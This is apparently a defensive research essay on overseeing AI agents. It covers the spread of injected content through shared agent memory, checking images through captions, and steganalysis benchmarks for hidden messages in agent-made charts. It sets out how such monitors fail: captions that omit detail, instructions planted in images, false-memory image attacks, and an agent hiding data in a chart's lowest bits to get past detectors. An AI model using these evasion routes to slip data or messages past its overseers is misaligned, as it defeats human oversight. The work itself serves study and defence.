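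Checking content when an agent saves it is still worthwhile. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a classifier that tested whether an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user caught all the infected memories from the main attack, but it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless memories that resembled instructions. Syed and colleagues' system stores only cleaned content, along with its trust score, so a later check can identify which items came from outside.

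*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) notes that a compromise is much harder to undo when agents share memory than in a single-agent system. Restoring one agent to an earlier state does little if it then reads the same image from the shared library again. Giving each agent its own album limits this, but the agents lose the convenience of a shared library.

### When quarantining one agent is enough

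Quarantining a single agent stops an outbreak only if the agent hasn't passed the image on, or if the overseer can find every copy. In Agent Smith's chats, with β near 1, a new carrier has a 50 per cent chance of passing the image on in the first round and an 87.5 per cent chance of having done so after three. After ten rounds there could be about 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58 carriers, so removing the original one would make almost no difference.

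Occasional cleaning is not enough either. *AgentWorm* (2026) projects how a self-copying attack would spread through a network in which each agent has five active contacts and people clear 5 per cent of infections per cycle. The projected spread is 21 to 32 times the threshold at which the attack can sustain itself. By the same formula, people would have to clear roughly 66 to 81 per cent of infections in every cycle to stop it. The projection assumes a uniform network, and an agent with fewer contacts would need less cleaning.

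*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) calculates how many others each infected agent infects by multiplying five factors: the contact rate, the time the agent stays active, and the probabilities that the content arrives, works and persists. For example, an agent with four contacts a day that stays active for five days, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, infects an average of 4 × 5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 2 others. If the overseer cuts the active time to two days by detecting and isolating such agents, the average falls to 0.8 and the outbreak dies out, even though some agents infect others before they are isolated.

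The quarantine has to cover files as well as agents. In one run in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Counting the infections those readers passed on, it accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Resetting an assistant's memory did not protect it from the next infected file. The overseer therefore needs a record of which agents received each image and which files they have made since, so that someone can withdraw the copies of the image and check those files before the agents go back to work.

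## Reviewing an image through its caption

Checking every image that agents store and exchange takes a lot of computing time, so an overseer may prefer to turn each image into text once and check the text. In caption-based review, one model (the *captioner*) describes the image, and a text-only monitor decides from the description whether to release the image. For the sales report, the captioner might write that the image is a bar chart of quarterly sales in four regions, with the tallest bar for the North and a company logo in the corner. The monitor finds no customer names or instructions in the caption and approves the chart.

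Reviewing an image through its caption is better than what happened in Ghostcommit, where no reviewer opened the image. But the monitor still depends entirely on what the captioner wrote down.

### The case for checking text

Companies already have good tools for text. DLP software can search a caption for protected names, and a person can read it in a few seconds. If the overseer's rules change, the monitor can apply the new rules to stored captions without processing the images again.

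Mazzoni and Failla (2026) used captions this way in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. They tested two text-only models, Jev and Laya, which can use written rules or past decisions and return a choice or a probability instead of prose. One of their five benchmarks consists of posts with images and other media from the social network Bluesky. A small vision-language model wrote a neutral description of the media, and Jev and Laya then judged 3,689 posts as safe or unsafe from the text alone.

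Text-only judging can also be fast. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter from the authors' company for protecting children online, which gives a language model only the text that OCR finds and the names of detected objects. The filter took 120 milliseconds per image, compared with 1,136 and 4,138 for two vision-language models on the same graphics card. A full caption takes more computation than a list of objects, because the captioner is itself a vision-language model. The overseer therefore saves money mainly when the captioner is small or several checks use the same caption.

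For a narrow question, a caption may work almost as well as the image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used a judging model to decide whether another model had answered a question that its image gave no basis for answering. The judge reached the same verdict from the caption as from the image in 98 per cent of 1,500 cases. In a larger test, it was slightly more likely to find fault when it had only captions, flagging 162 cases from the caption alone and 93 from the image alone.

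### Models that behaved better without the image

Some of the evidence for captions comes from research on how models answer harmful requests. Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Eyes Closed, Safety On* that most of the vision-language models they tested gave harmless answers to about 20 per cent of harmful requests when a picture came with them, and close to 100 per cent without the picture. The language models inside these systems had learned to refuse harmful text, and adding an image seemed to suppress that training.

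Their method, ECSO, has four steps:

1. The model answers the user's question with the image in view.
2. It judges whether its own answer is harmful. If not, the user receives the answer.
3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes a caption of the image with the user's question in mind.
4. It answers again from the question and the caption, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical.

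ECSO raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's share of harmless answers by 42.2 percentage points, to 90.3 per cent, when the images consisted of typed text, which is about the easiest thing to put in a caption. The gain was 37.6 points for generated pictures with typed text underneath, but only 10.4 points for pictures without text, where the model was already fairly safe.

Removing the image was important to the method. On one benchmark, the share of harmless answers fell from 91.8 to 85.6 per cent when the model saw the image as well as the caption. The instruction to be harmless probably helped too, since ECSO did better than the same model answering text-only versions of the questions.

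Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *VLSBench* that the questions in many earlier benchmarks often gave away the danger in the image, so a model could refuse without looking at it. They built 2,241 image-question pairs in which the question sounds harmless and only the image makes it risky. They concluded that models are safer with captions than with images, but on a sample of 200 pairs, captions raised the share of safe answers for one vision-language model and lowered it for the other.

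### A test in which captions helped less

*When Helpers Become Hazards* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SaLAD, a benchmark of 2,013 everyday questions with real photographs. In one example, a user shows their cycling gear and asks for advice before a 60-kilometre ride, and the model should notice that there is no helmet. About half the questions are harmless, to test whether models are too cautious.

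On a sample of 400 questions, captions raised the overall accuracy of Llama-3.2-Vision-11B from 63 to 67.75 per cent. About half of this gain came from harmless questions that the model had handled badly when given the image. Captions lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 66.5 to 63.75 per cent and that of InternVL2.5-8B-MPO from 63 to 54.5 per cent.

The table compares the two benchmarks on risky questions only. It gives the percentage of acceptable answers, with 200 questions per row.

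| Benchmark | Model | Image | Caption | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSBench | Qwen2-VL-7B | 16.0 | 22.5 | 29.5 |
| VLSBench | InternVL2.5-8B | 17.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| SaLAD | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 32.0 | 36.5 | 24.5 |
| SaLAD | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.0 | 27.5 | 23.5 |
| SaLAD | InternVL2.5-8B-MPO | 28.5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about 5 to 6 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. InternVL's 10-point fall on SaLAD is the hardest to explain that way.

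The studies probably disagree for several reasons. Lou and colleagues think that the risks in their photographs often lie in small details that captions leave out. By contrast, the most successful ECSO tests used typed text, and many of the VLSBench images were generated from written descriptions, so words could capture the danger fairly well. The captioning prompts also differed, as ECSO's included the user's question, whereas SaLAD's was only a general request for a detailed description.

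The studies also counted success differently. ECSO and VLSBench accept a refusal as a safe answer, but SaLAD requires a warning about the actual risk. A model can refuse without understanding the input. For example, Qwen2-VL-7B got its best VLSBench score when given neither the image nor a caption, mostly because it refused more often.

The benefit of captions may also be shrinking as developers train models to handle images safely. *SafeCap* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared models that saw an image with a text-only model that answered from captions those models wrote. For Qwen3.5-4B, the average safety score was 57.0 with the image and 39.4 from the caption. For the base version, which has had less training in handling images safely, the score was slightly higher from the caption, at 42.8 against 38.3. Caption scores ranged only from 38.7 to 42.8 across four captioners, which suggests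 that the text-only model's behavior largely determined the result.

These benchmarks all test whether a model answers a user safely, not whether a monitor can find a leak in an outgoing chart, so they are only indirect evidence for or against caption-based review.

### How much a caption can hold

If each word in a caption is a choice among roughly 1,000 plausible words, it carries about 10 bits, so a 100-word caption carries about 1,000 bits. An uncompressed chart of 1024 by 1024 pixels holds about 25 million bits. About 2^1,000 possible captions therefore have to cover about 2^25,000,000 possible images, an average of around 2^24,999,000 images per caption. Most of those images are meaningless noise, but the many versions of one ordinary chart that differ only in their lowest bits also share a caption.

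If a clean chart and an altered one have the same caption, the monitor has to pass both or hold both. A cleverer monitor doesn't help. Information theory states this as the *data processing inequality*. Let M be a hidden message, X the image, C the caption and V the monitor's verdict. The verdict depends only on the caption, and the caption only on the image, so

I(M; V) ≤ I(M; C) ≤ I(M; X)

where I is *mutual information*, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Azarafrooz (2026), in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, applies the same inequality to logs of agents' activity, where no later analysis can recover what an earlier step has erased.

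If hiding a message doesn't change what the captioner tends to write, the monitor will flag altered charts as often as clean ones. With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, it will catch 1 per cent of hidden messages, which is no better than picking charts at random.

Longer captions help little, because even 1,000 words carry only about 10,000 bits. The verdict needs just one bit, so a one-word caption would be enough if the captioner were told what to look for. But a captioner with a general instruction selects which details to report before the monitor has applied any of its rules.

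### Details that the caption leaves out

A captioner has to leave things out, and it may leave out the detail the monitor needs. In the sales report, it might describe the bars but skip a small-print footnote that names three customers.

Missing objects are especially hard to catch through a caption. In the cycling example, a caption can list every item in the photograph without mentioning that there is no helmet. Similarly, a captioner is unlikely to write that a slide lacks the "internal use only" label that company policy requires, unless someone asks it to check.

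Lou and colleagues have some evidence that ignorance of the safety rules isn't the main problem. Several models correctly answered more than 80 per cent of text-only questions about the relevant rules. They knew, for instance, that a certain behaviour was dangerous, but often failed to connect this knowledge with the picture. A text-only monitor can't make that connection if the caption omits the relevant detail.

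Training can make captions more useful. In SafeCap, Ma and colleagues rewarded a model when its caption led a separate text-only model to the same safety judgement as the first model's own answer. This raised average safety scores by 3.7 to 19.0 points when the trained model wrote a caption and then answered with the image still in view. Results were less consistent when the text-only model saw only the caption, which is the arrangement closest to caption-based review.

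### Descriptions that are false

A caption can also describe something that isn't in the image, either because the captioner made a mistake or because an attacker altered the image to cause one.

In *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026) studied agents that save images, with descriptions, in long-term memory. They altered images in ways that people would not notice but that caused models to misinterpret the content. In their example, an assistant's memory records a meal as free of an allergen that the meal contained. When the altered image introduced a new topic, the agents later repeated the false content in 58.4 per cent of tests on average across five memory systems.

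They also tested several defences with GPT-4o-mini. Using a language model to check each caption before the agent saved it made no difference, and the attack's average success rate stayed at 35.9 per cent. The false captions were fluent and plausible, so nothing in the text showed that they were false. Blurring the image before captioning reduced the rate to 15.6 per cent, and heavy JPEG compression to 18.8 per cent. The percentages look like counts out of 16 for each memory system, so the exact values are uncertain, but they suggest that a defence against this attack has to work on the image before the captioner sees it.

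This attack seems more effective than the pixel patterns in Chen and colleagues' tests, probably because making a model mistake one scene for another is easier than making it produce an exact tool call.

False descriptions are more serious when an agent acts on them. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) examined cases in which a model's unsupported claim about a screen or document, such as that a page belongs to an official website, was the reason for an action. In an audit of 500 tasks, such claims always led to the unsafe action when the agent had no defence, and did so 49.6 per cent of the time when it had a safety prompt.

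In caption-based review, the monitor approves a chart for release with only another model's text as evidence that the chart contains no customer names.

### A captioner that follows text in the image

An image can contain an instruction to whoever describes it, for example to leave something out. The captioner may follow the instruction and give the monitor a clean caption that doesn't mention it. It may also copy the instruction into the caption, and the monitor, usually another language model, might then follow it.

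The evidence for this failure is indirect. Chen and colleagues got commercial models to follow instructions written in document images, but they tested question answering, not captioning. ECSO does show a captioner copying text from an image. When the image contained a typed criminal request, the captioner quoted it, and the model reading the caption refused to help.

That was a good outcome, but it depended on the request being obviously harmful. An instruction to order 500 extra units looks like normal business to a planning agent. For an overseer, copying the instruction into the caption is still better than the other failure, because a monitor can search the caption for instructions. The captioner should therefore quote all text in an image, and the monitor should receive the caption as data and have no tools it could misuse.

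### Content that no description can reach

Even an honest and careful captioner can't convey everything in an image. Vision-language models can't report exact colour values, and an image can have three million of them, too many to list in a paragraph.

Bouzidi and colleagues shifted each colour value in their images by up to 16 of 255 levels, and the models described the wrong scene instead of reporting that someone had tampered with the picture. A message hidden in the lowest bits shifts each value by only one level, so a captioner that misses the larger changes is very unlikely to notice it.

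Captions also miss metadata and the small shifts in plotted values that chart-to-table extraction misses. Finding any of this requires software that reads the file itself or compares the chart with its source data.

### Systems that judge the words more than the picture

Giving the monitor the image as well as the caption is a sensible response to all these problems, but a model that receives both may still base its decision mainly on the text.

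In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with image-editing systems. They paired each of 660 safe and unsafe images with the same nine editing instructions, for 5,940 pairs. Some instructions were neutral, such as improving the image quality, some asked the system to reduce a risk by hiding sensitive content, and some had a harmful purpose. Because the instructions were the same for every image, any difference in how a system treated safe and unsafe images must come from the images.

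Google's system refused 87.1 per cent of the harmful instructions and OpenAI's 81.6 per cent. When the image was unsafe and the instruction neutral, they refused only 24.2 and 22.4 per cent. With a harmful instruction, refusal rates for safe and unsafe images differed by at most 0.4 percentage points. With a neutral instruction, they differed by 13.6 points for Google and 15.7 for OpenAI, so the image did have some effect.

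Whether a system should refuse to brighten a violent photograph is debatable, since it could be a news picture, so not every failure to refuse was a mistake. But both systems also blocked about 20 per cent of requests to hide sensitive content in unsafe images, though these are the edits a safety-minded overseer would most want to allow.

The main exception was sexual content, where Google's system allowed 65.2 per cent of edits to safe images and 24.4 per cent of edits to unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is because detectors for sexual images are already mature. No comparable detector exists for a chart that shows one company's confidential figures, so a harmless title such as "Quarterly sales by region" may well sway a monitor for the sales report. An overseer can test this by giving the monitor the same title once with a clean chart and once with a chart full of customers'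 names.

### Sending the caption instead of the image

An overseer can use the caption to decide whether to release the image, or it can withhold the image and send the planning agent only the caption. ECSO does this when it answers a second time without the image.

If the monitor checks the caption and then releases the chart, any customer records hidden in the chart's lowest bits go out too. Releasing only the caption holds back those bits and the file's metadata, and the recipient gets exactly what the monitor checked.

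When only the caption is forwarded, an agent can still send a few bits by choosing among visibly different charts if the caption reflects its choice, and a 100-word caption could in principle carry around 1,000 bits. An attacker's visible instruction can get through if the caption quotes it, and a false description reaches the planning agent as if it were fact. The overseer can reduce these risks by requiring a fixed form, such as one approved region name and one rounded figure per line, although the agent might still encode a little information in the figures.

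Captions leave out some of the detail in an image. In *SafeCap*, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 56.4 on six tests of visual ability when it saw the images, but the text-only model that worked from its captions averaged 46.6. In an example from Gou and colleagues, a general caption left out the positions of two elephants, and the model then answered a question about them wrongly. The manager who asked for a chart still needs the chart itself, but a planning agent that only needs four regional totals can work from a caption, though it would be better to take the totals straight from the database.

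### Adding OCR

The simplest fix is to run OCR on the original image and give the monitor the extracted text along with the caption. The captioner then can't hide a customer's name by leaving it out, as long as OCR can read the name.

Panchal and colleagues tested their system on 44 images in which any danger lay mainly in the text. It caught all 25 unsafe images, while the two vision-language models caught 21 and 14, but it also flagged 8 of the 19 safe ones. On the full set of 1,054 images, adding OCR and the language model to their image classifier raised accuracy by only 1.13 percentage points, or about 12 images. The system is proprietary and its developers ran the tests, so an overseer would want to repeat them.

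OCR can also miss text, such as the faint and distorted lettering in InkJect. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) notes that the text in AI-generated images may be misspelt, distorted or oddly oriented, so moderation systems may miss part of its meaning. A monitor should therefore look at the image when OCR and the caption disagree, for example when one includes a line of text that the other missed.

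### Asking specific questions

A general request for a description leaves the captioner to guess what matters. The overseer can ask for it directly. For the sales chart, useful questions would be:

- What are the exact labels on each axis?
- How many bars are there?
- Is there any text outside the title, labels and legend?
- Does any text address a reader or tell someone to do something?

The captioner should also be allowed to answer that it can't tell, because forcing a yes or no may lead it to guess. Specific questions work well when the overseer knows what a correct chart looks like, as with a routine sales report. They are less useful for unusual images, which may have problems nobody thought to ask about. The captioner can also write a general caption as a backup.

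Zhang and colleagues go further and don't accept a model's free text as evidence. Their system lists the conditions for each action and has specialised tools check them, using OCR, a web page's code and the description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. A fixed program then allows the action only if the checks support every condition. The system permitted no unsafe actions in 200 complete tasks and another 120 browser tasks. By comparison, five versions of a judge based on GPT-5.4 let through 79 to 99 per cent of unsafe actions.

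These results may not fully apply to images, because a web page has code that a tool can compare with the picture, while a PNG on its own has only pixels and metadata. When the tools in Zhang and colleagues' system didn't check one another, 40 per cent of attacks based on false beliefs got through. For a chart, the best second source is the table it was drawn from, if the overseer can get that table from the database rather than from the agent.

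### Enlarging parts of the image

An overseer can split a large slide into overlapping parts to keep its small print legible, and request a caption for each part. Four captions of 100 words each give the monitor about 4,000 bits, compared with 1,000 from a single caption of that length, and the captioner receives each footnote at a larger size. The overlap keeps a name from being cut at an edge.

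Captioning each part of an image separately should help with the small details that Lou and colleagues blame for the poor results on SaLAD, though they didn't try it. It won't help with relationships between distant parts of an image. In one of their photographs, the danger is that a plant on top of an air conditioner may fall. If the plant is in one part and the air conditioner in another, neither caption will reveal the danger, so the captioner also needs to see the whole image.

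Enlarging doesn't make hidden data describable either, and with five captions per slide, most of the cost advantage is gone.

### Using several captioners

Suppose three captioners each miss a customer's name in 10 per cent of charts. If their errors were independent, all three would miss it in 0.1³ = 0.1 per cent of charts. If they all fail on the same charts, the rate stays at 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues state that their own calculation for combined checks also assumes independence. It is too optimistic when an attacker controls several sources at once.

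Bouzidi and colleagues' false-memory attack is a warning for anyone reviewing images through captions. With one memory system, it succeeded against all five models they tested, at rates from 48.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini to 81.3 per cent for GPT-4.1. The models came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the attackers had no access to any of them. If the failures were independent, an altered image would fool all five about 8 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the attack exploits features that vision models tend to share.

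A stricter monitor could hold the image whenever any captioner flags a problem, but this would produce more false alarms. Three captioners that each wrongly flag 2 per cent of clean charts would together flag up to 6 per cent.

Varying the method probably makes more sense than varying the model. The overseer could have one model caption the original image and then a blurred copy, and hold the image if the two captions describe different scenes. This relies on the finding that blurring weakened the attack on memory. The blurred copy will lose small print, so OCR still has to run on the original. Bouzidi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the blurring may be able to design an attack that still works after blurring.

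## SADBench, a test of detectors for hidden messages

A program that works on an image's colour values can often detect that one has shifted by a single level, which a captioner can't report. SADBench, a benchmark published in May 2026, tested eight such programs. The two best caught nearly every hidden message when the images and the hiding method matched those they were trained on, but often missed almost all of them when either one changed.

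### How a detector finds a message nobody can see

Hiding a message in a picture changes its fine-grained statistics without visibly changing the picture. Suppose 900 samples in a photograph have the value 200 and 700 have the value 201. If a sender overwrites the lowest bit of every sample with an encrypted message, whose bits are effectively random, about 800 samples will end up with each value. The counts for 202 and 203, and for every other such pair, will also become nearly equal, which would be very unusual in an untouched photograph.

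Other hiding methods avoid this pattern, so a detector needs a more general approach. It first removes the visible content by predicting each pixel from its neighbours and keeping only the error, called the *residual*. For example, a row of pixels in a smooth sky might have the values 200, 201, 202, 203 and 204. Each inner pixel equals the average of the pixels on either side, so the residuals are all zero. If a sender changes the 202 to 203, the residuals become −0.5, +1 and −0.5, so the small change stands out once the brightness of about 200 is removed.

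Camera noise makes the residuals irregular throughout a real photograph, so no single residual can prove that the image contains a hidden message. The detector looks at the statistics of all the residuals together. A careful sender will therefore put the changes in grass or hair, where residuals are already large, and avoid the sky.

Older detectors use features that people designed. *Spatial rich models*, for example, run many different filters over the image, summarise the residuals as a long list of numbers, and pass the list to a classifier trained on clean and stego images. Neural detectors learn the features from examples. Early ones still began with a hand-designed filter. SRNet, which *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) describes as a widely adopted baseline, learns both the filtering and the final decision.

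### What SADBench tested

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stego Battlefield*, built SADBench because earlier benchmarks mostly hid random bits. They instead hid hateful memes and harmful written instructions to check whether the receiver got something usable. Seven of the hiding methods conceal one image inside another and five conceal text. The detectors are seven neural networks and a hand-built baseline that combines a spatial rich model with a set of classifiers. The cover images come from ALASKA#2, a collection assembled for steganalysis, and DIV2K, a set of high-quality pictures.

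The main score is F1, which combines missed messages and false alarms:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of stego images the detector catches, FP the number of clean images it flags, and FN the number of stego images it misses. The test sets contain equal numbers of clean and stego images, so a detector that flags every image scores 0.667, one that flags a random half of the images scores about 0.5, and one that flags none scores 0.

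### Results on familiar images

The table gives average F1 scores for the baseline and the two best networks when training and test images came from the same collection and contained messages hidden by the same method.

| Hidden content | Image collection | Hand-built baseline | StegNet | SiaStegNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | ALASKA#2 | 0.796 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Images | DIV2K | 0.679 | 0.988 | 0.986 |
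| Text | ALASKA#2 | 0.581 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| Text | DIV2K | 0.597 | 0.964 | 0.967 |

The baseline was close to useless against hidden text. On ALASKA#2 it classified only about 56 per cent of those images correctly, when guessing would get 50 per cent. The SRNet network also did poorly against DeepMIH, an image-hiding method, scoring 0.447 with an accuracy of 50.1 per cent. This may reflect its training more than its design, since *StegGNN* (2026) reports that SRNet can exceed 95 per cent accuracy against a different method after retraining on 100 or more pairs of cover and stego images.

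A stego image's visual quality is a poor guide to whether a detector will catch it. DeepMIH changed the colour values on ALASKA#2 by an average of 1.3 levels out of 255, less than any other image-hiding method, but SiaStegNet still scored 0.999 against it. An alert also doesn't mean that a message got through. Two of the text methods, HiDDeN and RoSteALS, never delivered a complete message correctly in the main tests, yet the best networks detected both almost every time. CLPSTNet, another text method, delivered 98.3 per cent of its messages without error on ALASKA#2.

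StegNet and SiaStegNet took about 1.5 milliseconds to check an image on a powerful graphics card, so one card could screen 100,000 images in two and a half minutes. Training a detector took at most half an hour. Most of the image-hiding methods took between 13.5 and 56.7 hours to train, and DeepMIH took 153. Sun and colleagues conclude that defenders need far less computing than attackers.

For an overseer of AI agents, this advantage is smaller than it looks. An agent with a code interpreter can write data into the lowest bits of a chart with a few lines of ordinary code and no training, a method SADBench doesn't include. Detectors generally catch this method easily when the data fills the whole image, but a short message is harder to detect. Hiding 1,000 bits in the report's chart of 1024 by 1024 pixels would change about 500 of its 3,145,728 samples, or 0.016 per cent. SADBench's image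 payloads are much larger, with up to 24 hidden bits per pixel in a test that varied their size.

### Results on unfamiliar images

An overseer rarely knows which hiding method to expect. Sun and colleagues therefore tested detectors on a collection or a hiding method absent from the training data. The table shows some of the results, including two of the better ones.

| Detector | Trained on | Tested on | F1, familiar | F1, unfamiliar |
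|---|---|---|---|---|
| StegNet | DS in ALASKA#2 | DS in DIV2K | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| StegNet | HiNet in DIV2K | HiNet in ALASKA#2 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| SiaStegNet | CLPSTNet in DIV2K | CLPSTNet in ALASKA#2 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| StegNet | RoSteALS in DIV2K | RoSteALS in ALASKA#2 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| StegNet | StegFormer | DeepMIH | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| SiaStegNet | HiDDeN | CLPSTNet | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| XuNet | CRoSS | HiNet | 1.00 | 0.88 |

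DS, HiNet, StegFormer and CRoSS all hide images. In the first four rows the hiding method stayed the same and only the source of the pictures changed. An F1 score of 0.03 on a balanced test set means that the detector caught at most about 3 per cent of the stego images. It labelled nearly every image clean, so an overseer could easily conclude that there were no hidden messages.

Changing the type of payload was just as damaging. When detectors trained on hidden images were tested on hidden text, or the reverse, their average F1 scores were between 0.10 and 0.30, worse than tossing a coin.

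New pictures affected the hiding methods less. CLPSTNet delivered 98.0 per cent of its messages intact when it was moved from ALASKA#2 to DIV2K, and 85.9 per cent in the other direction. With a new set of harmful instructions, the rate fell to 37.9 per cent. But a sender can check that a message is readable before sending the image, while the overseer usually cannot find out what the detector missed.

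Researchers call the problem with new pictures *cover-source mismatch*, and it affects more than SADBench. In *Tackle CSM in JPEG Steganalysis with Data Adaptation*, Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2026) trace it to training detectors on carefully controlled collections. Levecque, Klein and colleagues write in *Toward Reliable JPEG Steganalysis (at QF100)* that a detector can become completely ineffective on photographs developed with a different program, even if their visible content is extremely close.

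Mismatch can also cause many false alarms. *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019) reports on a hand-built detector trained on one photo collection. The detector wrongly flagged 122 of 500 clean images from that collection and 418 of 500 from another. It also caught 485 of 500 stego images in the second collection, so it would have looked excellent if judged only by its detection rate.

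Both kinds of failure can have the same cause. The detector learns what residuals normally look like in its training images and sets a threshold based on them. If images from a new source have different residuals, the detector flags clean images whose residuals are too rough and misses stego images whose residuals are smooth enough to pass as clean. An overseer with plenty of clean images from the new source could reset the threshold, which might recover some of the lost performance. F1 scores can't show how much, because they depend on the threshold.

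Training one detector for each known method, the obvious remedy, increases false alarms. If twelve detectors each wrongly flag 2 per cent of clean images and their errors are independent, together they flag 1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22 per cent. Sun and colleagues also warn that a group of detectors may miss a method that none of them was trained on.

Better training may help more. *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding* (2026) also found that leading detectors did no better than chance on unfamiliar collections, but its own detector scored at least 76.55 per cent on hiding methods with different designs. This is progress, but the detector is still far from practical. If the remaining errors were spread evenly over clean and stego images, it would flag about 23 per cent of clean ones. It can also recover part of the hidden picture, which may prove more useful. A reviewer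 can judge whether a name flagged by OCR matters, but a stego image looks normal, so without some recovered content the reviewer has little basis for telling a real alert from a false one.

### After an upload to social media

An overseer can't rely on the platform that delivers an image to destroy a hidden message. Sun and colleagues uploaded ten DeepMIH images to each of X, Instagram and Facebook, then downloaded them again. The hidden pictures survived on X and Instagram but not on Facebook, which compressed the images more heavily. When the researchers retrained the hiding method with a simulation of Facebook's compression, a degraded version of the hidden picture survived there too.

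Ten images per platform are enough to show that a delivery channel may leave a hidden message intact, but platforms can change their processing at any time. An overseer who wants to destroy messages without first detecting them has to alter the image before it goes out.

### Why balanced test sets flatter a monitor

In SADBench, half of the test images contain a hidden message. In a company's outgoing files the share is probably tiny, so a larger share of alerts would be false. Suppose a monitor detects 98 per cent of images with hidden messages and wrongly flags 2 per cent of clean ones. If it checks 100,000 images, of which 10 contain hidden messages, it will raise about 10 correct alerts and about 2,000 false ones.

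- Real alerts: 10 × 0.98 = 9.8
- False alerts: 99,990 × 0.02 = 1,999.8
- All alerts: about 2,010

About 10 of the 2,010 alerts are real, or one in 205. The same detector has an F1 score of 0.98 on a balanced test set, but its score on the company's images is 19.6 / (19.6 + 1,999.8 + 0.2) ≈ 0.01.

*Cover-aware Steganalysis* gives a similar example from police work. An investigator searches a suspect's hard drive with a detector that catches 95 per cent of stego images and flags 5 per cent of clean ones. If one image in a thousand is a stego image, the investigator can expect about one real hit and 50 false ones per thousand images.

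Lowering the false-positive rate helps far more than raising the detection rate, which is already near its maximum. The next table keeps detection at 98 per cent, which is optimistic because a stricter threshold normally misses more messages.

| False-positive rate | False alerts in 100,000 images | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 2,000 | 0.5 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 100 | 9 per cent |
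| 0.01 per cent | 10 | 49 per cent |
| 0.001 per cent | 1 | 91 per cent |

A social network would need an even lower false-alarm rate. According to *The Need for Steganalysis in Image Distribution Channels* (Steinebach, Liu and Ester, 2019), users share up to 100 million new images a day. At that volume, one false alarm per million images would still mean 100 a day.

SADBench is too small to show whether a detector meets such a standard. Its ALASKA#2 sample has 7,200 images, and a fifth are set aside for testing, which gives 1,440 clean test images. Even if a detector flagged none of them, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.2 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or some 200 false alarms in the example above. The detectors that scored a perfect 1.000 in SADBench could therefore still produce alerts that are nearly all false.

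Researchers have long known about this gap. *Moving Steganography and Steganalysis from the Laboratory into the Real World*, a position paper, concedes that most published results, including its authors' own, apply only "in laboratory conditions".

An overseer can learn more from a mediocre detector by counting alerts per agent. If an agent sends 200 clean charts and the false-positive rate is 2 per cent, the detector should raise about 4 alerts. If 20 of the 200 contain a message, it should raise about 23. That increase is a strong signal even though no single alert is convincing. This method works only if false alarms are spread fairly evenly across agents. An agent that always draws the same kind of chart might set off the detector every time even if none contains a message, so the overseer should compare the agent's alert count with its own record from a period when someone had checked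 its output.

### Setting the false-positive rate in advance

Measuring a false-alarm rate of one in a million directly would take millions of clean images. Two studies of JPEG files derive the rate from a statistical model instead. Both methods work only on files saved at the highest quality setting, 100, which about 15 per cent of photographs on Flickr use.

A JPEG file stores each block of 8 by 8 pixels as whole numbers that describe its brightness pattern. When a program turns these back into pixels, it gets fractions and has to round them. In a clean image saved at quality 100, the rounding errors follow a distribution that hardly depends on the camera or the editing software. Changing the stored numbers to hide a message spreads the errors more widely.

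Levecque and colleagues compare an image's rounding errors with those of known clean images, using a standard statistical test whose false-positive rate the overseer can choose. On 70,000 clean photographs, the method kept to the chosen rate even when that rate was below one in 10,000. However, it detects hidden messages less reliably than methods without such a guarantee.

In *Size-Independent Reliable CNN for RJCA Steganalysis*, Butora and Bas apply a neural network to the same rounding errors. They found that its scores for clean images follow a bell curve whose width depends predictably on image size. They can use this curve to calculate the threshold for a chosen false-positive rate, and the measured rate on real images stayed close to the chosen one for rates as low as one in 10,000. The network also detected hiding methods it had not seen in training, which most of SADBench's detectors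 could not do reliably.

This approach avoids much of the mismatch problem because it relies on a property of the file format instead of the picture. But a chart that an agent saves as a PNG has no JPEG rounding errors, so an overseer can't apply either method to it directly.

### Charts and screenshots instead of photographs

SADBench's two collections contain no separate set of charts or screenshots, so an overseer can't use its scores to judge how well a detector would do on the sales report. Moving between two general picture collections can reduce a detector's F1 score from 0.99 to 0.03, and moving from photographs to bar charts could well do the same.

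Research on hiding data in charts supports the concern that a detector trained on photographs may have trouble with charts. Ye, Li and colleagues (2023) built *InvVis*, which hides a chart's source data in its picture so that a reader who has only the picture can recover the data and redraw the chart. They decided against training it on photographs because charts consist largely of uniform areas and have different image features. Zhang, Li and Wang (2020), who built an earlier system called *VisCode* for the same purpose, found that a method made for photographs often garbled its messages on the clean backgrounds of charts.

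Neither study shows whether detectors can find the hidden data. VisCode includes a "steganography defense" test, but it measures how much of the message survives after someone rotates, brightens or compresses the chart. Ye and colleagues measured how much data InvVis can hide and how little the picture changes. InvVis can store about 5.5 bits per sample, which would be 17 million bits in the report's chart, but it recovers the data only approximately.

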